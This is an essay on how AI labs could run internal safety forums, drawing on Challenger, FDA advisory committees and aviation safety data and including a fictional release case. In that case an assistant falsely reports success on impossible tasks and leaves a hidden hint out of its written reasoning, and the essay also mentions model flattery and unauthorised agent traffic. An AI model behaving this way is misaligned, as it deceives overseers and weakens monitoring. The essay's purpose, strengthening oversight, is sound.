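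Evaluators have sometimes accepted these reasons. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers saw the report with and without its redactions and judged the redactions justified on balance. Readers lost much more to redaction a year later, when Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers, which, if true, would also be bad for safety. But readers had to take METR's judgment largely on trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards on that basis, because the science is too young for people to rely on opinions they can't check.

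Inside a lab, secrecy between teams can hide facts that would change a decision, and nobody will ask for a fact they don't know exists. Teams can avoid some of this harm because a warning is often less sensitive than the evidence for it. For example, a researcher can tell a product manager that a test for deception has become unreliable without describing the test. The manager can reply that a customer, identified only as a bank, will start using the model on Monday.

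## What do safety forums in other industries show?

The evening before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, engineers argued against the launch for more than two hours, but the officials with the final say never heard about their objections. The US drug regulator usually follows the public votes of its expert advisers, but it chooses when to ask them. US airlines, aircraft makers, unions and their regulator agree on safety measures together. Fatal accidents fell steeply after they began doing so, though it is hard to tell how much their work contributed.

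### The night before Challenger

NASA's launch reviews were far more formal than Rowe's Sunday Soviets. Contractors certified their parts in writing, and project managers at NASA's centres checked them. The review then went to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, found that NASA had followed this procedure for that launch.

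The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint against hot gas. Morton Thiokol, in Utah, made the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Rubber stiffens in the cold and fills a gap more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, the seals had been at 53°F (12°C), and engineers had found the worst leakage of soot past the first ring.

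On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers presented this evidence by telephone, and Robert Lund, their vice president, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled", but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said the rule might force NASA to wait until April. Somebody pointed out that soot had leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse, but he could not quantify the danger.

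He could have found one in NASA's flight records. That evening the managers compared only the flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear pattern between 53 and 75 degrees. The Presidential Commission later added the undamaged flights to the comparison.

| Seal temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with seal damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the temperature cutoff after the accident. The comparison would still have been a better answer to Mulloy than photographs of blackened grease, but nobody at NASA or Thiokol had made it.

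Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson showed their managers photographs and sketches, and stopped when they could not get anybody to listen. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves, and Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody spoke.

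Lund later testified that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly. That night the company instead tried to prove that it was not ready, and couldn't. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer, although Mason denied that NASA's remarks had much effect on him. OpenAI's testers faced much the same burden of proof in April 2025, when they felt that a model was slightly off.

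Reinartz decided not to tell his superiors about the argument. Shortly before midnight, he and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about bad weather facing the booster recovery ships but did not mention the seals. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, therefore did not know about the engineers' objections. They also did not know that Mulloy had placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985, after seal damage on an earlier flight, and had then waived it six times in a row. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. Thomas testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree limit, though hindsight may have influenced his testimony.

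### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses. She argued that engineers and managers at both organisations had, over several years, come to regard seal damage as normal, because the shuttle kept returning safely and each review accepted a little more damage than the last. She called this the "normalization of deviance". On the final night, in her view, the managers applied NASA's usual standards of evidence, under which an engineer's unease counted for little without numbers. She did not think they had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

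The commission's own evidence gives Vaughan considerable support. In August 1985 managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every earlier case of seal damage and advised that it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight, but NASA kept flying. So telling senior people about the danger was not enough. Vaughan's theory explains those years better than it explains the last night, when the engineers had stopped accepting the risk and the people at the top did not know.

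If Vaughan is right, a regular forum could even do harm, because people who discuss the same fault every Sunday and see nothing terrible happen may get used to it.

### Columbia and technical authority

NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing 81.7 seconds after liftoff, and the shuttle broke up on its return 16 days later, again killing seven. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes Scott Hubbard, the only NASA official on the investigating board, as saying of the physical cause that "the foam did it". Engineers had asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not get them, partly because foam had hit earlier shuttles without causing a disaster.

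The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found overconfident managers who relied on layers of regulations and lost sight of the fundamentals of safety. It had expected a vigorous safety organisation, unlike the weak one the Rogers Commission had described. The board recommended an independent technical authority. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," a board member, Stephen Turcotte, told Warwick of FlightGlobal. According to Spaceflight Now, only the authority would grant waivers to technical standards and decide what counted as an anomaly. It would also verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch, and NASA headquarters would fund it directly, outside the shuttle programme.

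These duties match what went wrong in 1986. Mulloy had waived a constraint he had imposed himself. His project had not classed seal erosion as an anomaly, so the anomaly-tracking system did not pick it up.

The new arrangement let objectors reach the person who decides, but that person could still overrule them. An independent group judged that NASA had met 12 of the board's 15 conditions before shuttles flew again in July 2005, according to BTW Media. That flight also shed a large piece of foam. Before the next flight, in 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard them and overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter at the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials put their objections on record, and the crew came home safely.

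NASA flew 22 shuttle missions after Columbia without losing another crew. This is weak evidence that the reform worked, because even at the old rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about two in three.

### Drug advisers who vote but do not decide

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug in the United States. In some harder cases, it first calls a committee of outside experts, who question the company and the FDA's staff in public and then take a vote that does not bind the agency.

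*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) found that the FDA departed from 22 per cent of its advisory committees' votes, and was stricter than its advisers in three-quarters of those cases. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered a partly overlapping period and found less disagreement, mostly with the FDA less strict than its advisers.

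| | Zhang and colleagues | Daval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2008–2015 | 2010–2021 |
| Products | Drugs, devices and other medical products | Prescription drugs |
| Votes compared | 376 | 298 |
| FDA departed from the vote | 22% | 12% |
| Usual direction | Stricter than the committee (75% of departures) | Approval after a "no" (20 of 25 departures on new drugs) |
| Followed until | One year after the vote | November 2022 |

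The last row probably explains much of the difference in direction. The committees voted against 66 new drugs, and the FDA had approved only eight of them a year after the vote. It approved more in later years, often when new evidence may have been available. Among the drugs it eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a "yes" and 700 days after a "no". A vote against a drug therefore usually meant a long delay or no approval.

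But Zhang and colleagues also found the FDA less willing than its committees to take safety action, such as adding a warning to a product already on sale. This finding rests on few cases, because only 27 of the 376 meetings were about safety action, according to RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*.

High agreement does not prove that the advisers changed anybody's mind. Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may have predicted what the FDA would do anyway, or that the FDA may have organised the committee to favour the decision it wanted. Still, voting in public makes advice harder to ignore. When the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021 after a nearly unanimous vote against it, the decision caused a public controversy. A chief executive who overrules a safety committee in private does not face that kind of controversy.

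The FDA can avoid the embarrassment by not asking an advisory committee. It referred 55 per cent of the drugs it approved in 2010 to a committee, but only 6 per cent in 2021, according to FAS's *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre, said he would like to move away from votes on individual drugs, which he considered redundant and a lot of work. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports seven committee meetings since President Trump's return to office, compared with 22 in the same months a year earlier. Tidmarsh then denied that the agency would abandon the panels, as BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms* reports.

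The committees have survived, and in September 2026 the FDA announced a national search for new members (FDA, 2026). But whoever chooses the members also has power. In July a panel narrowly voted to let pharmacies make medicines from four peptides that the FDA had restricted three years earlier over safety concerns. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) notes that nobody had rigorously tested the peptides for the proposed uses. FDA staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest before the panel met, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded* (Millman, 2026) reports that patient and consumer representatives also often have ties to groups that drug companies fund.

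### Airlines that share their near misses

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team brings US airlines, aircraft makers and unions together with their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It began in the late 1990s, after a White House commission called for cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. An FAA official and an industry representative lead it jointly.

The team's analysts study accidents and near misses, identify what contributed to each, and rate possible remedies by how much risk they would remove and how practical they are. The members then agree on which to adopt, and each carries out its own part voluntarily. The team does not decide whether a particular aircraft may fly. One early remedy was a warning system that compares an aircraft's position with a terrain map and alerts pilots who are about to fly into a hillside. The FAA also made this system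 compulsory, so the team cannot take all the credit for it.

Much of the team's later work has relied on shared data. Pilots report their own mistakes, usually without being punished, and airlines collect recordings from routine flights. Since 2007 the nonprofit MITRE has pooled this information with the names removed. An airline can learn that its pilots make unstable approaches to a certain runway more often than other airlines' pilots do, without finding out which rivals do better.

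The FAA credits the team with helping to cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. To calculate this risk, analysts add up the share of people on board who died in each crash, so a crash that kills half of them counts as a half, and divide the total by the number of flights. This is a sensible measure of a passenger's risk, but a few crashes can change it a lot. If the true average were one fatal accident a year, 37 per cent of years would have none and 26 per cent would have two or more, by chance alone.

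There are other explanations for part of the fall. The government used the mid-1990s as the baseline for its own target, and those were unusually bad years, so some improvement was likely anyway. Airlines were also replacing old aircraft with more reliable ones. Flying became safer in much of the world, too. Arnold Barnett of MIT calculated that the worldwide risk of death per boarding fell from one in 2.7 million in 1998–2007 to one in 7.9 million in 2008–2017. Some of the team's remedies spread abroad, which makes its effect even harder to isolate. The team probably helped, but nobody can say it caused an 83 per cent fall.

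US passenger airlines then went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, until an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found records of helicopters and airliners coming close to each other there 15,214 times since October 2021. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Nobody had acted on this warning in time to prevent the collision.

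### How the forums compare with an AI lab

| | NASA's launch reviews, 1986 | FDA advisory committees | Commercial Aviation Safety Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | NASA and contractors' staff | Outside experts, with patient, consumer and industry representatives | Airlines, makers, unions and the regulator |
| Authority | Senior NASA managers decide | Committee advises, FDA decides | Members agree on voluntary measures, and the FAA can make rules |
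| Records | Signed certificates that left out the engineers' objections | Public minutes and votes | Published safety measures, confidential data |
| Independence | Weak, since the contractor depended on NASA | Stronger, but the FDA picks the members and the cases | Members have a stake, but their interests differ |
| Shared data | Seal history did not reliably reach the top | Trial results go to the whole committee | Many airlines pool their records |
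| Pressure to proceed | A launch the next morning | Companies and patients waiting for a drug | No single launch at stake |

AI labs probably differ most from airlines in lacking an agreed measure of harm. Everyone in aviation agrees that a crash is a failure and can count crashes, so the team can rank its remedies by how much they would reduce the risk. Labs can count some events, such as break-ins by their models, but they have no common unit for comparing a model that flatters people with one that hides its mistakes. They also cannot use past cases to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

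Time matters nearly as much. Airliners stay in service for decades, so a remedy is still useful if the team takes two years to agree on it. Even the FDA's median wait of 74 days after a favourable vote is longer than the 50 days between OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and its launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. The Challenger teleconference had the least time of these forums, because the engineers had one evening to find the pattern in 24 flights.

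Airlines also have reasons to cooperate that AI labs lack or feel less strongly. They fly the same few types of aircraft, so one airline can learn directly from another's near miss, and a crash can frighten passengers away from all of them. An AI lab that describes what went wrong in training may reveal how it built its model.

The FAA's presence makes the airlines' promises more believable, because the agency may later impose a rule on a member that ignores an agreed remedy. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can report what they find, but they cannot order either company to change anything. But a regulator's presence does not guarantee that hazards are fixed. The FAA had access to years of records of close calls near Washington, and it ran the airspace where they happened.

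## How would such a forum work inside an AI lab?

A forum modelled on the Sunday Soviets could meet for an hour a week, with about a dozen people present, including whoever decides on releases. The researcher who found a problem would explain it in person. If the problem was serious, the researcher could hold the release until the chief executive overruled them in a signed note.

No lab is known to run a meeting like this. The design is pieced together from the wartime record, the theory of advice, experiments on groups and forums in other industries, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

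| Element | Choice | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 12 people who know different things, including the person who decides | A board of outsiders |
| Frequency | Weekly, and within a day if any member asks | Only before a major release |
| Chair | A senior employee with no stake in the launch date, whom the directors appoint for two years | The chief executive |
| Papers | One page per finding, one page from the product team and a list of missing tests | The full test reports |
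| Junior staff | Whoever ran a test presents it, and the chief executive speaks last | The head of safety presents everything |
| Decisions on the spot | More tests, extra safeguards or a smaller first release | Anything, including a full release |
| Power to block | A researcher and a colleague from another team can hold a release, and the chief executive can overrule them in writing | An absolute veto |
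| Dissent | In the objector's own words, before the decision | Minutes that give only the outcome |
| Route to the directors | Every overruled hold, at least two working days before release | A quarterly summary |

### Who is in the room

The lab should choose attendees for what they know. Besides the chief executive, the forum needs the product manager for the next release, one person each from training and security, someone who reads customers' complaints, and the researchers with findings to report. Adding people who know only what everyone else knows would make it harder for the others to get a hearing, as the experiments on hidden profiles suggest. If the chief executive sends a deputy, the deputy needs the authority to make decisions, or they will have to wait for another meeting.

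A board of outsiders would be more independent. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) points out that a contract can make such a board's decisions legally binding. But outsiders take longer to learn how a company works, and the precedents are discouraging. Google shut down its advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of the members. The police equipment company Axon had an ethics board for three years. Then the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon's board had two official meetings a year and Google's council planned four, which is too few for a lab that may launch a model between meetings.

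Insiders can meet every week, but they may come to see things as management does. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes a division of labour common in banks. Managers build the product and handle its risks, risk staff advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the directors. Critics say the risk staff are often too close to the people making the profits and adopt their attitudes. The risk staff may also fail to notice that they see only what the managers choose to show them. Safety researchers who meet the same product managers every week could develop both problems.

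For this reason most researchers would attend only when they had a finding, and only the directors could remove the chair. Internal auditors could check the forum. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) recommends such auditors because they are independent of senior management, though he warns that management can capture them too. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write that auditing the rules for releases and overrides costs less than auditing models and disrupts launches less. Every quarter the auditors could sample findings that never reached the agenda and ask why. This safeguard is plausible but unproven, since Schuett found no good study of whether the banks' arrangement reduces risk.

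### From first internal use to launch

Weekly meetings give people several chances to raise a problem before anyone has promised a date. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases are roughly 110 days apart, which leaves time for 15 meetings between two of them. OpenAI launched a model 50 days after cancelling the previous one, which left time for seven. If a board met only quarterly, both decisions could have fallen between two of its meetings.

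The forum should discuss a model before the lab's own staff start to use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced systems will be deployed first inside the companies that build them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that regulators can observe a public release but not internal use, so colleagues may be the only people able to notice a problem during internal use. Mills reported that labs might keep some models for internal use only, and a forum limited to public releases would never discuss those models.

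After that, the forum would discuss the model again at fixed points. The EU's code of practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, already calls for companies to choose points in a model's life for lighter tests, such as after a certain amount of training or when the model reaches a wider group of users. A lab could use the same points for the forum.

Labs also release many small updates, and members who had to examine every one would soon stop reading carefully. Only updates that add an ability, give the model new access or weaken a safeguard would go on the agenda automatically. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users might not have met any of these criteria, so any tester who felt uneasy about an update could also put it on the agenda.

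The papers should be short. A researcher writes one page on the finding, how sure they are and what result would change their mind. The product manager writes another on the planned date, the promises to customers and the cost of a week's delay. The chair lists the required tests that nobody has run. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can hide an important fact from a board in a long document, and a one-page limit makes that harder. Each member also sends the chair a one-line opinion before the meeting, so that the group can discuss any disagreement from the start.

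Rowe's visitors were famous for approving new equipment on the spot. At an AI lab, the quick decisions should mostly be cautious. The chief executive could order another test, a new filter or a smaller first release before the meeting ended, because a mistaken order would waste a few days and be easy to reverse. A full release is harder to reverse, so nobody could approve one during the meeting.

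### Speaking up without losing a job

Any employee could put a finding on the agenda without a manager's permission, or ask the chair to present it without naming them. If the head of safety presented every finding, the forum would repeat the arrangement at Bomber Command, where Dyson's case had to go through Dickins.

Some would still keep quiet, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff around the start of October 2026 gives them a reason. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which was auditing the incident. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR. The third, a programme manager named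 Jasmine Wang, said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

OpenAI said it had found a pattern of violations of its rules on handling information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the investigation. Huo (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that the company disputes the claim that it punished the three for being outspoken about safety. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the three wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak, and a forum depends on people being willing to speak.

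Employees elsewhere have often suffered for speaking out. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found harm to the whistleblower's career prospects in 43 to 57 per cent of cases. The sample came from public lists of notable whistleblowers, so it probably leaves out many people whose employers fixed the problem. But a researcher deciding whether to object will also think of the notable cases.

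The law offers limited protection against retaliation. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that California's labour commissioner can fine a company no more than $10,000 for each act of retaliation, although the employee can also sue. SB 53 does not protect contractors, whom labs often use to test models.

A lab would therefore have to add its own protection. For a year after somebody raised a finding, no manager could dismiss them, cut their pay or cancel their shares without a review by the chair, who would report every such case to the directors. Because a researcher who owns shares loses money if a delay lowers the company's value, the lab could also pay the chair and any permanent safety members entirely in cash.

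The lab could also write the forum's rules into its published safety framework. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observed that a company might release a model against its own safety policy without breaking any law. Under SB 53, a large developer that did this would now be breaking the law, and LawAI explains that any employee who reports a violation is protected. If the forum's rules were in the framework, a researcher whose hold on a release was ignored would be reporting a breach of the law, without having to show that the release could kill more than 50 people.

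More discussion also means more people who could leak a secret. Researchers could leave dangerous details out of the one-page papers and show them in a secure room to the few people who need them. The chair should state in writing what each member may tell outside evaluators, so that nobody loses a job for crossing a limit they didn't know about. A forum might also prevent some leaks. The whistleblowers in the 30 cases tended to turn to more independent, outside bodies as time went on, which suggests that some would have kept their concerns internal if they had got an answer.

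### Three grades of power

A lab could give its researchers a place in the discussion, a right to a written answer, or a right to hold a release.

| | Discussion only | Written answer | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a researcher can do | Raise a finding | Demand a reply within five working days | Stop the release until the chief executive overrules the hold |
| What the chief executive has to do | Listen | Accept or reject the finding, with reasons | Give signed reasons before the release and send them to the directors |
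| Main cost | An hour a week | A few hours for each finding | Some delayed launches |
| Likely failure | Nothing changes | The reply comes after the launch | The chief executive overrules every hold |

Discussion alone is probably too weak. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports interviews with 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. One, whose company had well-defined review procedures, joined a major project three months before the launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The interviewees generally had much more control over measuring a problem than over getting it fixed. Most of them did not work on catastrophic risks, so safety researchers at the leading labs may have more influence. But formal release reviews did strengthen the interviewees' position, which is some evidence for going beyond discussion.

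A written answer makes somebody responsible. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), which draws on 25 interviews and a survey of more than 300 people in product roles, found that a sense of diffuse responsibility held people back from acting on ethical concerns. With committed leaders and clear principles, some responsible practices were up to 14 times more likely. This suggests that a product manager will take a finding more seriously if the chief executive has to sign the reply, though a survey can't show that the leaders caused the difference.

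A written answer may come only after the decision has been made. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) warns that an objection recorded after a decision shows that somebody heard it, but not that it could have changed anything. A hold avoids this problem by requiring the answer before the decision, so it is the best of the three options for a lab that wants the forum's findings to affect what it does.

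A researcher could place a hold only with a colleague from another team who had checked the evidence. The two would state what harm they feared and what would persuade them to lift the hold. The chief executive could overrule them after two working days. A vague doubt, like that of the GPT-4o testers, would get a quick test and a written answer but not a hold. The record would name the chief executive but not necessarily the objectors. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that only an independent supervisor should know who they are. In the forum, the chair could keep their names.

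The theory of delegation supports a hold that nobody can overrule, and the two-day minimum is a small step in that direction. But an absolute veto would let two people block an update that made customers safer, and the wartime dispute over Window showed that waiting can also lead to deaths. Schuett and colleagues describe a compromise in which a company's directors can override its ethics board only with as large a majority as the board had. That might suit a release with a catastrophic risk, but directors could hardly vote on every dispute over a filter.

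Any of these powers could become merely symbolic. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop something is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. Twice a year, the chair could place a hold on a minor internal release without warning the engineers, to check whether the release stops.

Postponing fixes is a less obvious way for the forum to lose its force. A few of the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had agreed with product teams to spread fixes over several releases. This can be sensible, but a busy team can easily forget the later fixes. The forum would give every postponed fix a deadline, and an overdue fix would automatically hold the next release.

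### One release in six weeks

Suppose a lab has built Teal, an assistant that can read a customer's files, send email and make payments. The lab, the model and all the figures are fictional.

The forum first discusses Teal on Tuesday 2 February 2027, because the lab's staff will start using it the following Monday. The product manager hopes to launch in March but has not promised anybody a date. The members learn from the chair's list that nobody has tested what Teal does when a task is impossible. The chief executive orders the test during the meeting.

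On 9 February a researcher reports that Teal leaked private information. She gave it a folder of 500 files and asked for a summary of one, and in 9 of 150 trials the summary included private details from another file. The product manager replies that the lab's application never gives Teal more than 40 files at once, and shows her the usage logs. She repeats the test with 40 files and finds no leak in 600 trials. If the true rate were one in 200, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of finding none. On 16 February she withdraws the finding, on the written condition that anyone who raises the limit above 40 has to reopen it.

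The results of the impossible tasks arrive the same day and show that Teal falsely reported success on 28 of 400, compared with 8 for the lab's current model. The researcher who ran the test and a security engineer place a hold. The product manager's figures show that four-fifths of the waiting customers want Teal to prepare work that a person will check. The rest want it to make payments overnight with nobody watching. A false report would annoy customers in the first group but could ruin a company in the second.

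On 23 February the chief executive therefore agrees to a narrower release, in which the user must confirm every payment and outgoing message. The overnight mode must wait until Teal's rate of false reports falls to 2 per cent, the current model's rate. The researcher and the engineer lift the hold, and the product manager sets the launch for 9 March.

A junior researcher raises a third problem on 2 March. The lab watches for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that Teal writes before it acts. He gave Teal questions containing a hidden hint. When Teal used the hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the current model. He wants four weeks to build a better monitor. A colleague from another team confirms the result, and they place a hold. The product manager objects that customers have already arranged staff training for the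 launch and that a rival has just released a similar assistant.

The chief executive overrules the hold on Thursday 4 March. In the signed note, she reasons that Teal cannot pay or send anything without the user's confirmation, and that another monitor checks its actions regardless of what it writes. She adds that a single unauthorised action missed by both monitors would prove her wrong, and that the lab would then withdraw Teal. That evening the directors receive her note, along with the researcher's objection that a user who has to confirm 50 actions a day will soon stop reading them. They have two working days to step in and choose not to. Teal goes on sale on 9 March. A week later the forum reads the first complaints and sets a date in April to review the override.

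The researcher may well be right about the users. If he had only had a right to discussion, launch day could have arrived without anybody answering him. A right to a written answer would have made the reply due on 9 March, the day of the launch. The hold made the chief executive answer five days earlier and commit to a condition for withdrawing the model, but it did not give him his four weeks. He might have got them if he had found the problem in February, before customers had made their plans.

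### If rivals do not wait

Restraint at one lab can benefit its rivals. The lab that built Teal gave up its overnight customers for a while, and a competitor with a less honest model may have won them. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that each company can slow only its own pace.

A lab would lose much less time and revenue from most of a forum's decisions than from a pause. An extra test takes days, and a narrower release still brings in most of the revenue. Publishing the forum's rules would not help competitors build better models. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that a lab start by publishing who holds which powers, because it can do so alone and without slowing down. Other labs could then copy the rules, or would have to explain why they had not. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the companies had all settled on the word "pacing",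 though using the word does not commit them to a delay.

The objection still applies to a hold of several months, because a forum can give a chief executive better reasons to wait, but only an agreement or a law can make other labs wait too.

### How to tell whether it works

Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative figure is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. Counting meetings or holds would reveal little. Many holds, for example, might mean that researchers are vigilant or that the checks earlier in development are poor.

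| Measure | Good sign | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Findings raised before the launch date is fixed | A growing share | Staff may raise trivial ones early |
| Decisions changed after a finding | Some every quarter | A product team may ask for too much so that it can give way |
| Time from the first sign of a problem to the forum | Shorter | The first sign is often clear only afterwards |
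| Holds that later events proved right or needless | Few right ones overruled, few needless ones upheld | A disaster that a delay prevented leaves no trace |
| Careers of people who raised findings | Similar to their colleagues' | The numbers are small |
| Overdue fixes | None | The promises may be vague |

The speed at which warnings reach the forum is especially important. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A weekly meeting with people from security and training might have shortened that delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want labs to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If findings from one model are still unresolved when the lab trains the next, the forum is falling behind.

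Published policies are a poor substitute for such figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 10 per cent for its risk culture because the only sign of it in the policy was a plan to update the safety measures. That score applies only to the written policy, and staff may behave better or worse than it suggests. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, mentions a more practical test from the EU's code, which is whether staff use the internal reporting channels and whether the company responds appropriately.

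The directors should judge people by how they made a decision as well as by its outcome. A surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, and a chief executive could avoid blame by never releasing anything difficult. To judge her fairly, the directors should ask whether she saw the evidence and answered the objection.

The lab should start counting about six months before the first meeting to have a baseline. But with only six releases a year and three findings for each, a rise from four changed decisions to eight could easily be due to chance. The directors would have to read the cases as well as count them.

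They should also decide in advance what would count as failure. A reasonable rule would be to redesign or close the forum if, after a year, no finding has changed a decision and the chief executive has overruled every hold. That would mean either that the findings were trivial or that nobody acted on them, and the researchers could make better use of the hour by testing models.
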